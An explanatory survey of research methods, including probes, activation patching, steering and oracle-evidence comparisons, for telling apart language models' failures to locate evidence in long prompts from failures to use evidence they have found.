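# Separating failures to locate evidence from failures to use it in neural networks

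## What it means to locate evidence and to use it

A neural network can fail to locate the information that settles a question, or it can locate that information and still give a wrong answer. Researchers try to tell these failures apart, mostly in large language models (networks trained to predict the next piece of a text) and in related models that take in images or sound.

Suppose a company gives a language model a long supply contract and asks how much notice either party must give to end it. Clause 14 sets the period at 60 days, but the model answers 30. Two different failures could produce this same wrong answer. The model may never have picked out clause 14, and the 30 may have come from a payment clause forty pages earlier. Or it may have picked out clause 14 and carried "60 days" forward, but later processing produced 30 instead, perhaps because 30 days is a very common notice period.

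The evidence is the information that determines the correct answer. Here it is the wording of clause 14, but in other cases it is in an image, a recording or the model's own weights, which are the numbers set by training. The locating stage is the part of the computation that finds the evidence and brings it to where the model computes the answer. The use stage turns the located evidence into the answer. A decomposition is any procedure that assigns an error, or a share of errors, to one of these stages.

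A model's behaviour alone seldom shows whether it failed to locate evidence or failed to use it. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on a task close to the exercise above. Each model received a whole commercial contract, the longest about 301,000 characters, with a question about one type of clause. It had to copy out the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". GPT 4.1 gave that reply wrongly at a rate of 7.1%, and a compressed version of the open model Qwen3 8B did so at 30.6%. In these cases the model could have missed the right sentence, or picked it out and then classed it as irrelevant, and the transcript would read the same. A low rate doesn't show that a model located the right text either. Gemma 3 4B never gave the reply wrongly but still had one of the lowest scores for correctness, because it returned the wrong text.

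The distinction matters first because the two failures need different repairs. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, studied language models that search a document collection many times before answering. They call an error a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved a document sufficient for the answer, and a utilization gap if it did but still answered wrongly. Better search queries help with retrieval gaps but not with utilization gaps, which call for better checking of what the agent has already retrieved. Two of their agents, Kimi K2.6 and Deepseek V4 Pro, answered 69.2% and 68.6% of the questions correctly, but most of Kimi's errors were utilization gaps, while most of Deepseek's were retrieval gaps.

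The two explanations also differ in how much one has to show. To conclude that the model missed the clause, one has to show that the information never arrived. The knows-but-misreports diagnosis, the claim that a model holds the correct answer internally and outputs a different one, requires showing that the correct answer was present in a form the rest of the network could have used, and that the output departed from it. If so, a user has reason to distrust the model's reports as well as its reading, and an engineer can hope to get the right answer out without teaching the model anything new. Both consequences depend on the model knowing the answer, and the usual evidence for that is a classifier that an experimenter trained using the correct answers.

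### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the process as a series of additions. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result to it. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), information that a layer has added stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

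Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For a position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

The query $q_i = x_i W_Q$ and the key $k_j = x_j W_K$ are learned transformations of the residual stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors. This is the softmax function: the exponentials make every weight positive and the division makes them sum to 1. The head then adds the following vector to the residual stream at position $i$:

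$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The weights $a_{i,j}$ determine where the head reads from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable. In the contract example, a head at the end of the question could put 80% of its weight on the tokens of clause 14 but copy only the fact that they contain a number of days, without the number. By the definitions above, that is still a locating failure because the evidence never reached the place where the model forms its answer, even though a plot of the attention weights would make it look like a success.

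The second part of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that attention moves information, while the MLP layers do more abstract processing. Ferrando and colleagues report that the MLP has been compared to a memory, in which certain patterns in the incoming vector activate certain neurons, and each active neuron adds its own stored vector to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one logit, or score, for each token it could output next. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

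Researchers have to choose where locating ends and use begins, because nothing in this computation marks the boundary. Every layer may do some of each, and evidence can reach the answer in several steps. Researchers typically pick a token position and a layer, then test whether the evidence has reached that point.

### Reading internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's internal states. To test whether "60 days" has reached the end of the prompt, a researcher would run the model on many contracts, save the vector at the last position in some layer, and label each vector with the correct notice period. The researcher would then train the probe on some of the vectors and test it on the rest. If the probe beats a stated baseline, the notice period is decodable at that layer.

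The baseline matters because a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned word labels, which it could only get right by memorising them. A good probe does well on the real task and badly on the random one. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports their finding that linear probes tend to pass this test and non-linear ones tend to fail it.

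A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats such a result as weak evidence that the property is absent, since it shows only that a linear classifier could not recover the property at the chosen point. Inferring absence would have been wrong in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, where Huang and Chang (2025) changed an image model's object count by swapping internal states from which a probe recovered the count poorly. Even an excellent probe does not show that the network uses the property, because networks also encode properties incidentally, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed on synthetic tasks.

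Many studies report a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores answers for how likely they are to be wrong, and gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three wrong answers and 0.7 and 0.3 to two right ones. The wrong answer has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Because AUROC only compares pairs, it doesn't reflect how rare errors are. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 might catch 80% of errors while flagging 15% of correct answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, that probe would flag 80 wrong answers and 1,485 correct ones.

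Attention attribution treats the positions with large attention weights $a_{i,j}$ as the ones the answer is based on. It needs no training and is intuitive. But a head's output also depends on the vectors being weighted, so a weight of 0.9 on a position whose transformed vector is close to zero contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a position with a large one. Ferrando and colleagues describe corrections that multiply each weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to. Researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all.

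The logit lens reads an intermediate state as if it were the final one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes applying the model's final rescaling and matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream after some layer, then checking which tokens get the highest logits. If "60" leads at layer 20 of the contract run and "30" leads at the output, that is not enough to conclude that the model had the answer and lost it. The lens gives implausible readings in some models, and researchers have responded by training a translation for each layer (the tuned lens). The "60" might also come from another clause that contains the number, rather than from clause 14.

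### Changing internal states

Every instrument so far observes a run without touching it, which leaves correlations. The remaining ones intervene.

Ablation removes or neutralises a component and measures the change in output. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) uses the component's average output instead, because zeros can push the later layers into states that never arise in normal operation. If the answer changes, the network needed that component for something, though perhaps something as general as producing grammatical English. An unchanged answer may mean that the component was not contributing, or that another compensated for its loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup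 heads that become active only when a researcher disables the usual ones; in one study the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and measures the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal states. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's state with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component's saved state carried information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer.

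The usual score rests on the logit difference, $LD$, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome":

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the effect. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the effect, and 1 means it restored all of it. Scores can fall outside that range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. Negative scores are common because some components push towards the wrong answer.

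A patch can improve the score either by raising the right answer's logit or by lowering the wrong answer's. Suppose the corrupted run gave "Paris" a logit of 10 and "Rome" 12. A patch that raises "Paris" to 13 brings the difference to +1, but so does a patch that leaves "Paris" at 10 and damages the model so that "Rome" drops to 9. Both have a recovery of 0.5, though only the first raised the logit of the right answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well. The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another subject.

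The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the state it replaces was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a later component needs two inputs at once, restoring only one doesn't restore the answer, but corrupting either one destroys it. If the component needs only one of the two, restoring either one restores the answer, and corrupting only one leaves it intact.

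For the contract, a researcher might write a second version in which clause 14 sets the period at 90 days, then copy the last token's state from one run into the other, one layer at a time. The layer at which the answer begins to follow the copied state is a fair estimate of where the evidence has reached the last token. The method works best when the model gets both versions right. Stöhr and colleagues restrict their patching to such pairs, since a model that fails on the clean input has no correct behaviour to restore. The results therefore describe how the model succeeds, and whether the same parts are at fault when it fails needs a separate test.

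Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal states during a run to change its output. The simplest form is $x \leftarrow x + \alpha u$, where $u$ is a direction, often one that a probe found, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A fixed vector pushes every input the same way, so a push towards "left" corrects the model when the object is on the left but misleads it when the object is on the right. Stöhr and colleagues therefore amplify whatever lean a head already has towards either side. They applied this to about 1% of the attention heads in the language part of three vision-language models, and accuracy on questions such as left or right rose by 1.4, 6.5 and 7.9 percentage points. This is decent evidence that those heads carried usable information in some of the failed cases. But a gain under steering does not by itself identify the original fault, since a strong enough push can compensate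 for a weakness elsewhere in the model.

These instruments are most convincing in combination. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer to do a short chain of arithmetic, with six silent "thought" positions between the question and the answer, and tested how the last number in the question reached the answer. Several attention heads at the answer position put high weight on that number. A probe could read the number at the answer position but at none of the six thought positions. When corrupting the number made the answer wrong, patching the thought positions restored the correct answer in 0% of cases, and patching the answer position after the second layer restored it in 100%. All three instruments indicate that the number went straight to the answer position, and one of them, patching, is an intervention.

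### Sorting the errors

The results of most studies of the two stages fit the same table, whether or not they print it. The percentages below come from Liu and Zhu, who selected the 366 questions on which some of their six agents retrieved a sufficient document and others did not. Each row sums to 100%.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence located | Both stages worked (73.8%) | Use failure (26.2%) |
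| Evidence not located | Memory, inference or luck (2.2%) | Locating failure (97.8%) |

The lower left cell, where a model answers correctly without locating the evidence, is a check on the whole scheme. If this happens often, "not located" does not explain much, because the model had another route to the answer. The cell is nearly empty for these search agents, but it was far from empty in *Sufficient Context* (2024). Joren, Zhang and colleagues gave models retrieved text and sorted the cases by whether that text contained enough to answer the question. When it did not, the strongest models of 2024 were still right 35–62% of the time. Some of these correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer with no text, so plain recall from training cannot account for all of them.

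The upper right cell depends heavily on what counts as located. Liu and Zhu count a question as located once the agent finds one sufficient-grade document, even if the annotators marked several. For gpt-oss-120b, the weakest agent, 43.2% of the supposed use failures were cases in which the agent had found only part of that set. The treatment of unfinished runs matters just as much. For Kimi K2.6, leaving out runs that ended without an answer cuts the share of retrieval gaps among its errors from 48.0% to 24.4%.

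Other researchers divide these failures more finely. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) separately labels failures to localise evidence, select it, integrate several pieces and convert the result into an answer. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses a language model to label errors and reserves "hallucination" for answers that contradict the retrieved text, which a two-stage account would count as misusing located evidence. Finer labels describe errors better, but the same difficulty remains, because somebody still has to decide what shows that the evidence was there. Some errors will not fit any single label, because fixing them requires repairing both stages.

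Any decomposition raises two questions: what did the researchers take as the sign that the model had located the evidence, and what intervention tested it? For Liu and Zhu, the sign is that a document human annotators had graded beforehand appears in the search results. The comparison in the table holds the question fixed but includes no intervention, so it can't rule out that an agent that searches well may also reason well. For claims about the inside of a network, the sign is more often a probe or an attention map. In the contract case, a weight of 0.8 on clause 14 would answer the first question but not the second. Answering the second requires changing what the model carries forward from clause 14 and checking whether the 30 changes.

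## Supplying the evidence and seeing whether errors remain

The simplest way to separate the two failures requires no access to a model's internal states. A researcher gives the model oracle evidence, meaning evidence known to be sufficient, and counts the remaining errors. In the contract example, the researcher would paste only clause 14 above the question. If the model now answers 60 days, the original error looks like a failure to locate the clause. If it still answers 30, the error appears to be a failure to use the clause, since the model had no other text to search.

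*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) made this comparison with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using documents in which human annotators had marked the relevant passages. One task was to decide whether a research abstract supports a claim, contradicts it or has no information about it. GPT-4 was right on 84.3% of the claims when it received the abstract and a few worked examples. Adding the annotated passages to the prompt raised accuracy to 94.7%, eliminating about two thirds of the errors. On a reading comprehension task, adding the annotated passages made little difference (89.3% without them, 88.7% with them), and supplying them without the surrounding text lowered accuracy to 82.7%.

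This simple count can mislead because when an abstract has no information about a claim, there is no passage to supply, and its absence may reveal the answer. The fall to 82.7% also suggests that the annotated passages were not always sufficient by themselves, so some of the remaining errors may still have come from missing evidence.

### Longer prompts around the same evidence

The comparison can also run the other way, starting with a short problem the model can solve and lengthening it without changing the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and three closed ones, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude Sonnet model, none of which is current. The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), writing short programs (HumanEval)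 and a synthetic task of summing three variables from a list of 50 with their values. Du and colleagues split each problem into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them.

To check retrieval, the researchers asked Llama and Mistral in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word. A recitation that differed at all from the original scored zero. The table gives the results with essays as filler.

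| Model and task | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, 30,000 tokens | Exact recitation, no filler | Exact recitation, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama, maths | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama, programs | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
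| Mistral, maths | 70.6% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 84.6% |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54.1% | 33.8% | 97.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral, programs | 34.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 91.0% |

Du and colleagues report losses of between 13.9 and 85 percentage points despite perfect retrieval. The 85-point loss is Llama's on the sums, but retrieval was not perfect there, since exact recitation had also fallen to 83%. The 13.9-point loss is Mistral's on multiple choice at 7,500 tokens, and some losses were smaller, such as Llama's 5.4 points on maths at the same length. Several other results fit the claim well. For example, Llama recited the multiple-choice problems as reliably at 30,000 tokens as with no filler, but its accuracy fell by 24 points.

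The summing task has the largest losses, but they are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Locating the evidence includes picking out the three values that the question asks about, and a model can recite all 50 values without doing that. Recitation is therefore a poorer test of locating on this task than on the others.

The essays might also have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. At 30,000 tokens Llama still lost 48 points on the sums and 7 on maths, and Mistral lost 30 on maths. The closed models, which Du and colleagues tested only with blank space, mostly held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini stayed at 100% on the sums, and Gemini's maths score rose by 6 points. Claude was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple choice. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a score this low probably reflects refusals or answers in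 the wrong format as well as any loss of reasoning.

In a stricter test on Llama and Mistral, Du and colleagues masked the filler, so that every attention head gave it zero weight and could read only the evidence and the question. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 50 points on the sums and 21 on multiple choice, and Mistral's losses ranged from 8 to 34 points. Distraction by the filler therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the models may still have failed to locate the evidence. Position affects how these models compute attention weights, so an unfamiliar distance could lead a head to read the wrong part of the evidence. Du and colleagues connect the losses to a bias in the positions that models are trained on.

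The last variation put the blank space first and the evidence directly before the question, so the distance between them stayed short however long the prompt was. Llama's loss on the sums shrank from 48 points to 20, and Mistral's loss on maths from 30 to 8. On multiple choice, Llama lost 19 points with the evidence next to the question and 20 with it far away. The losses therefore seem to have at least two sources. Much of the loss on the sums came from distance, which suggests the model had trouble locating the evidence. Llama's loss on multiple choice hardly depended on distance, so it is the better candidate for a failure to use the evidence caused by length alone.

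### What recitation proves

Perfect recitation on request shows that the text was available to the model and that the model could find the evidence when told to. The model still may not have located that evidence while solving the problem. The recitation prompt names the sections to copy and even supplies the first heading, whereas the solving prompt contains no such instruction, so the two runs can involve different computations.

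One example in Du and colleagues comes closer, because the sign that the model found the evidence appears in the same run where it tries to solve the problem. The problem sets $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$, and asks for $x_3$. After 25,000 spaces, the model wrote that $x_2$ equals 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of $x_2$ and could not solve the problem. The value was already in its own working, so a failure to find it in the long prompt can't explain the error.

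Du and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's maths score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark.

Although the model could evidently retrieve the evidence, the gain does not show what share of its errors occurred at the use stage, because the new prompt makes both stages easier. The model has less text to search, the evidence is closer to the question, and the prompt is back to a length at which the model reasons well. The result of restating a single value near the query is ambiguous in the same way. Some of the gain is also unrelated to length, since the remedy raised Mistral's score from 70.6% to 76.2% even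 with no filler. Du and colleagues conclude that the division into retrieval and problem solving is itself inconclusive, because a model can do well at each separately and still fail on the long problem.

### Four versions of each question

A comparison between long and short prompts also leaves out what the model could have answered with no evidence. Haizhou Xia's protocol in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* adds that case. Each model answers the same question under four conditions:

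- **No evidence:** the question alone.
- **Full context:** the question with the complete long text.
- **Retrieved evidence:** the question with three chunks of the text, which a keyword search selects.
- **Oracle evidence:** the question with only the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer.

The recovery score for a condition $c$ is the share of the benefit of oracle evidence that the model still obtains in that condition:

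$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $S$ is an answer score from 0 to 1, based on word overlap with the right answer. A recovery of 0 means the condition was no better than no evidence, and 1 means it was as good as the oracle passages. Recovery makes sense only if oracle evidence helps, that is, if $S_{\text{oracle}} > S_{\text{no}}$.

On 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.241 with no evidence, 0.733 with the full context, 0.590 with retrieved evidence and 0.767 with oracle evidence. Recovery is (0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241) = 0.94 from the full context and (0.590 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241) = 0.66 from retrieved evidence. The published figures are slightly lower, 0.906 and 0.639, because Xia computes recovery within groups of similar questions, limits it to the range 0 to 1, and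 averages over the groups in which oracle evidence helped.

The main results cover HotpotQA, a similar dataset called 2WikiMultiHopQA, and a synthetic set with prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

| Recovery score | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, full context | 0.583 | 0.535 | 0.515 |
| Synthetic, retrieved | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.842 |
| HotpotQA, full context | 0.906 | 0.787 | 0.719 |
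| HotpotQA, retrieved | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.536 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, full context | 0.610 | 0.534 | 0.369 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, retrieved | 0.381 | 0.367 | 0.215 |

On the synthetic set, the models did well when given a few relevant chunks, but the full text gave them only about half of that benefit. On the two realistic sets the order reversed, and the models did better with the full text, apparently because the keyword search often missed a passage that the question needed. Stronger search methods narrowed this gap. Two other models, from the Llama and Mistral families, showed the same reversal.

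A model can have a high recovery score and still make many errors. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 fell 0.267 short of a perfect score with the full context and 0.233 short with only the oracle passages, so most of the shortfall remained when the model didn't have to search for the evidence. Some of what remained is failure to use the evidence, and some is probably due to incomplete annotation or strict scoring, because the score with oracle passages is not a true upper limit. On the synthetic set, Qwen2.5 scored higher with retrieved chunks (0.975) than with oracle passages (0.903).

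The synthetic results may also reflect truncated prompts. In a larger run, Xia varied the prompt length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5's recovery from the full context fell from 0.999 to 0.599, 0.301 and 0.163. At 32,000 tokens, it was near 0 for evidence in the first eight tenths of the prompt and 1.0 for evidence in the last tenth. Xia interprets this as a collapse in how well the models use long text. But a model that received only about the last 4,800 tokens of each prompt would produce almost the same numbers, since the evidence would fall inside that window about 60%, 30% and 15% of the time at the three longer lengths. At the two longest lengths, the two Qwen models and Gemma were also within 0.013 of one another, which is easier to explain by something in their shared set-up than by three separate weaknesses. If the prompts were cut, the missing evidence never reached the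 network, so the resulting errors were not failures to locate or use it. Truncation is only a suspicion, because Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens. Asking the models to repeat the first line of the prompt would test it.

### Labelling the errors that remain

The protocol also gives each failure a label, by comparing the passages that the model cites with the annotated ones.

| Label | Rule |
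|---|---|
| Localization | The cited passages barely overlap with the annotated evidence, and the answer is wrong. |
| Selection | The model cites some relevant evidence, but the set is incomplete or contains many distractors. |
| Integration | The cited passages largely match the annotated evidence, but the answer is still wrong. |
| Conversion | The cited passages support the right answer, but the model gives the wrong value, name or format. |

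The first two labels roughly correspond to failures to locate evidence and the last two to failures to use it. To test the rules, two annotators, one of them Xia, labelled 300 failed answers without seeing the automatic labels and then settled their disagreements. The rules matched the settled labels on only 154. The worst category was integration, which the rules assigned 74 times and the annotators 16 times. This is unsurprising, since a model that cites the right passages but answers wrongly can satisfy both the integration and conversion rules.

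The rules' totals are closer to the annotators' when the labels are merged into two stages, locating evidence and using it. The rules assigned 145 failures to locating and 155 to use, while the annotators assigned 165 and 126 and set aside the other nine as unreadable or ambiguous. Even when the totals are similar, the labels for individual answers can differ. The rules also count some harmless answers as failures. With retrieved evidence on the synthetic set, Qwen2.5 had an answer score of 0.975, but the rules labelled 43.5% of its answers as conversion failures because they apply a stricter standard than the score. Xia therefore uses the labels only to describe broad patterns.

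### Moving the task itself

In the experiments described so far, the question stayed in a position that models handle easily. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the whole problem, including the question, between the end and the middle of a long prompt. They audited 11 long-context benchmarks and found that none controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. They then tested nine models on 50 school maths problems per condition.

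The largest drop was in Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash. With 64,000 tokens of other maths problems and their solutions as filler, it solved 96% of the problems placed at the end of the prompt but only 8% of those in the middle. With encyclopedia and news text as filler, it solved 98% at the end and 100% in the middle. The model's accuracy therefore fell sharply only when the problem was in the middle and the filler was other maths problems.

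The wrong answers suggest that the models often answered a filler problem instead of the one they were asked to solve. Across the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end, where many matches were probably coincidences between small whole numbers. A model could copy such an answer when the filler includes solutions. But in a run with 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems, 77% of MiMo-v2-Flash's wrong answers still matched, so it had apparently worked many of them out. Using evidence correctly to solve the wrong problem is closer to a locating failure than a use failure, although the model failed to locate the task rather than the evidence.

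Zhang and colleagues then ran a duplicate-at-end test, in which they left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. At 64,000 tokens, this raised MiMo-v2-Flash's score from 8% to 96%. Kimi k2.5 also came within 2 points of its end-position score. Two other models remained further below their end-position scores. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 0% to 84%, compared with 94% when the problem was only at the end, and GLM-4.7-FlashX rose from 56% to 78%, compared with 90%. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models came within 4 points of their end-position scores.

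The test shows that a model can still solve the problem when the filler is present, but not how the model failed with the middle copy, which it can now ignore. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the duplicate makes the problem more recent, prominent and frequent at the same time. Repetition alone greatly improves accuracy in some models. When they put both copies in the middle of an 8,000-token prompt of unanswered problems, accuracy rose from 40% to 92% for Kimi k2.5 and from 22% to 70% for MiMo-v2-Flash. Qwen 2.5, with solved problems as filler, stayed at 4%. No test of this kind shows whether a probe could have read the problem's position from the model's internal states.

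The end-position scores also indicate that if length alone harms these models on school maths, the effect is small. Zhang and colleagues tested five of the models without any filler. With about 64,000 tokens of solved problems before the task, all five scored within 6 points of that baseline, and three scored above it. Each condition had 50 problems, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

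Newer models have partly overcome the position effect. With solved problems as filler at 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 scored within 4 points of their end-position scores, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. With unanswered problems as filler, all four models lost between 16 and 56 points across the three lengths tested. Zhang and colleagues note that this condition may measure distraction by the other questions more than the effect of position.

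### Treating citations as a sign of locating

Supplying evidence shows how often a model fails when search is easy. To diagnose a particular failure, some researchers instead ask the model to quote its evidence. If the quotation is right but the answer is wrong, they classify the error as a failure to use evidence.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, applied this to 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their test sets contain pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence, which is correct in one note and contains a medical error in the other. For example, one note might name *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection and the other *Haemophilus influenzae*. The model receives each note separately, quotes the text it identifies as wrong, writes a short analysis and labels the note as containing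 an error or not.

A model gets a pair right only if it flags the faulty note and clears the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that across four test sets in three languages. The best, Qwen3 32B, scored 28.0%. GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti ran on one English set for comparison, scored 42.3%.

The most common failure was to flag both notes. On that English set, the models on average cited the faulty sentence in the faulty note in 70% of these failed pairs, with individual models ranging from 46% to 87%. A randomly chosen sentence would be right 12.6% of the time. In 38% of the failed pairs, the models also cited the corresponding sentence in the correct note. Zhang and Beheshti call this a localization-judgment gap, meaning that the models find the relevant sentence but can't judge it. A stricter check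 based on sentence similarity gave a similar figure to the 70%, between 65% and 67%.

But 12.6% is too low a baseline. The prompt lists the kinds of error to look for (diagnosis, management, medication, treatment or the organism causing the disease), and the model is supposed to answer "no" unless it can quote the wrong text. A model inclined to answer "yes" therefore needs a sentence to quote, and it can use the list to choose one. Picking a sentence that states a diagnosis or a treatment would do much better than picking one at random, even if the model did not suspect that the sentence was false. The results on the correct notes support this reading. In more than half of the failed pairs where the models cited the faulty sentence, they also cited its corrected version, which contained no error. Zhang and Beheshti concede that prominence may explain part of the result, and they do not claim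 that the models understand what they cite.

Even a sincere citation would cover only part of the evidence. Whether *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is an error depends on the sentence, the patient's symptoms and test results, and the medical facts that connect them. A model that quotes the sentence may have missed a laboratory result three lines earlier or failed to recall the relevant medical fact from its weights. Either would be a failure to locate evidence under the definitions used here.

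Other studies have found citations and answers failing together. In the claim-checking task described above, Elbakian and Carton scored the overlap between GPT-4's quotations and the annotated passages from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.76 when the model's label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. The quotations attached to wrong labels still covered most of the marked evidence, and the low overlap came mainly from extra passages that annotators had not marked. The gap therefore may not mean that the model failed to locate the evidence, although it appears to reverse the clinical result. The scoring may also explain some of the gap, because if an abstract contains no relevant evidence, a model that wrongly claims to find some has to quote something, and any quotation counts as wrong. On a set of health questions, the overlap did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers.

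A model generates its quotation alongside its answer, and nothing guarantees that it used the quoted text to reach that answer. For this reason Elbakian and Carton treat prompted explanations as unfaithful by definition, and ask only whether a wrong quotation predicts a wrong answer. Quoting the evidence first gave GPT-4 no advantage on this task. It labeled 83.3% of the claims correctly in that order, and 87.0% when it gave the label first, where the quotation couldn't have contributed to the label.

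The two notes in each clinical pair differ only in the sentence at issue, so comparing a model's verdicts on them partly tests whether the verdict causally depends on that sentence. Whenever a model flagged both notes, replacing the faulty sentence with its correction had not changed the verdict. The model may have read the sentence but lacked the knowledge to judge it, or it may have been going to answer "yes" anyway and quoted the most plausible sentence as justification. Comparing the effect of deleting the cited sentence with that of deleting another sentence would help distinguish these explanations.

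## Probing for where the answer sits in a long prompt

A quotation is part of a model's output, so it can't reveal evidence that the model located but did not report. A probe might, because it reads the internal states directly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict where in a long prompt the relevant item was, and found that the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers. The paper's subtitle, *When Transformers Know but Don't Tell*, is a name for cases where a model knows something but misreports it.

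Lu and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on two tasks. In the key-value task, the prompt lists 100 pairs of long random identifiers, and the model has to return the value for a given key. In the document task, the prompt contains a question, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and 30 related documents, only one of which contains the answer. Models of that period often did worse when the relevant text was in the middle of a long prompt, a weakness that newer models have partly overcome.

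The researchers placed the correct item at 11 roughly evenly spaced positions, such as the 1st, 10th and 20th pair, and generated 10,000 prompts for each position. They saved each layer's vector at the last token of every prompt. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict which of the 11 positions held the correct item, and tested it on prompts that shared no pairs or documents with the training prompts.

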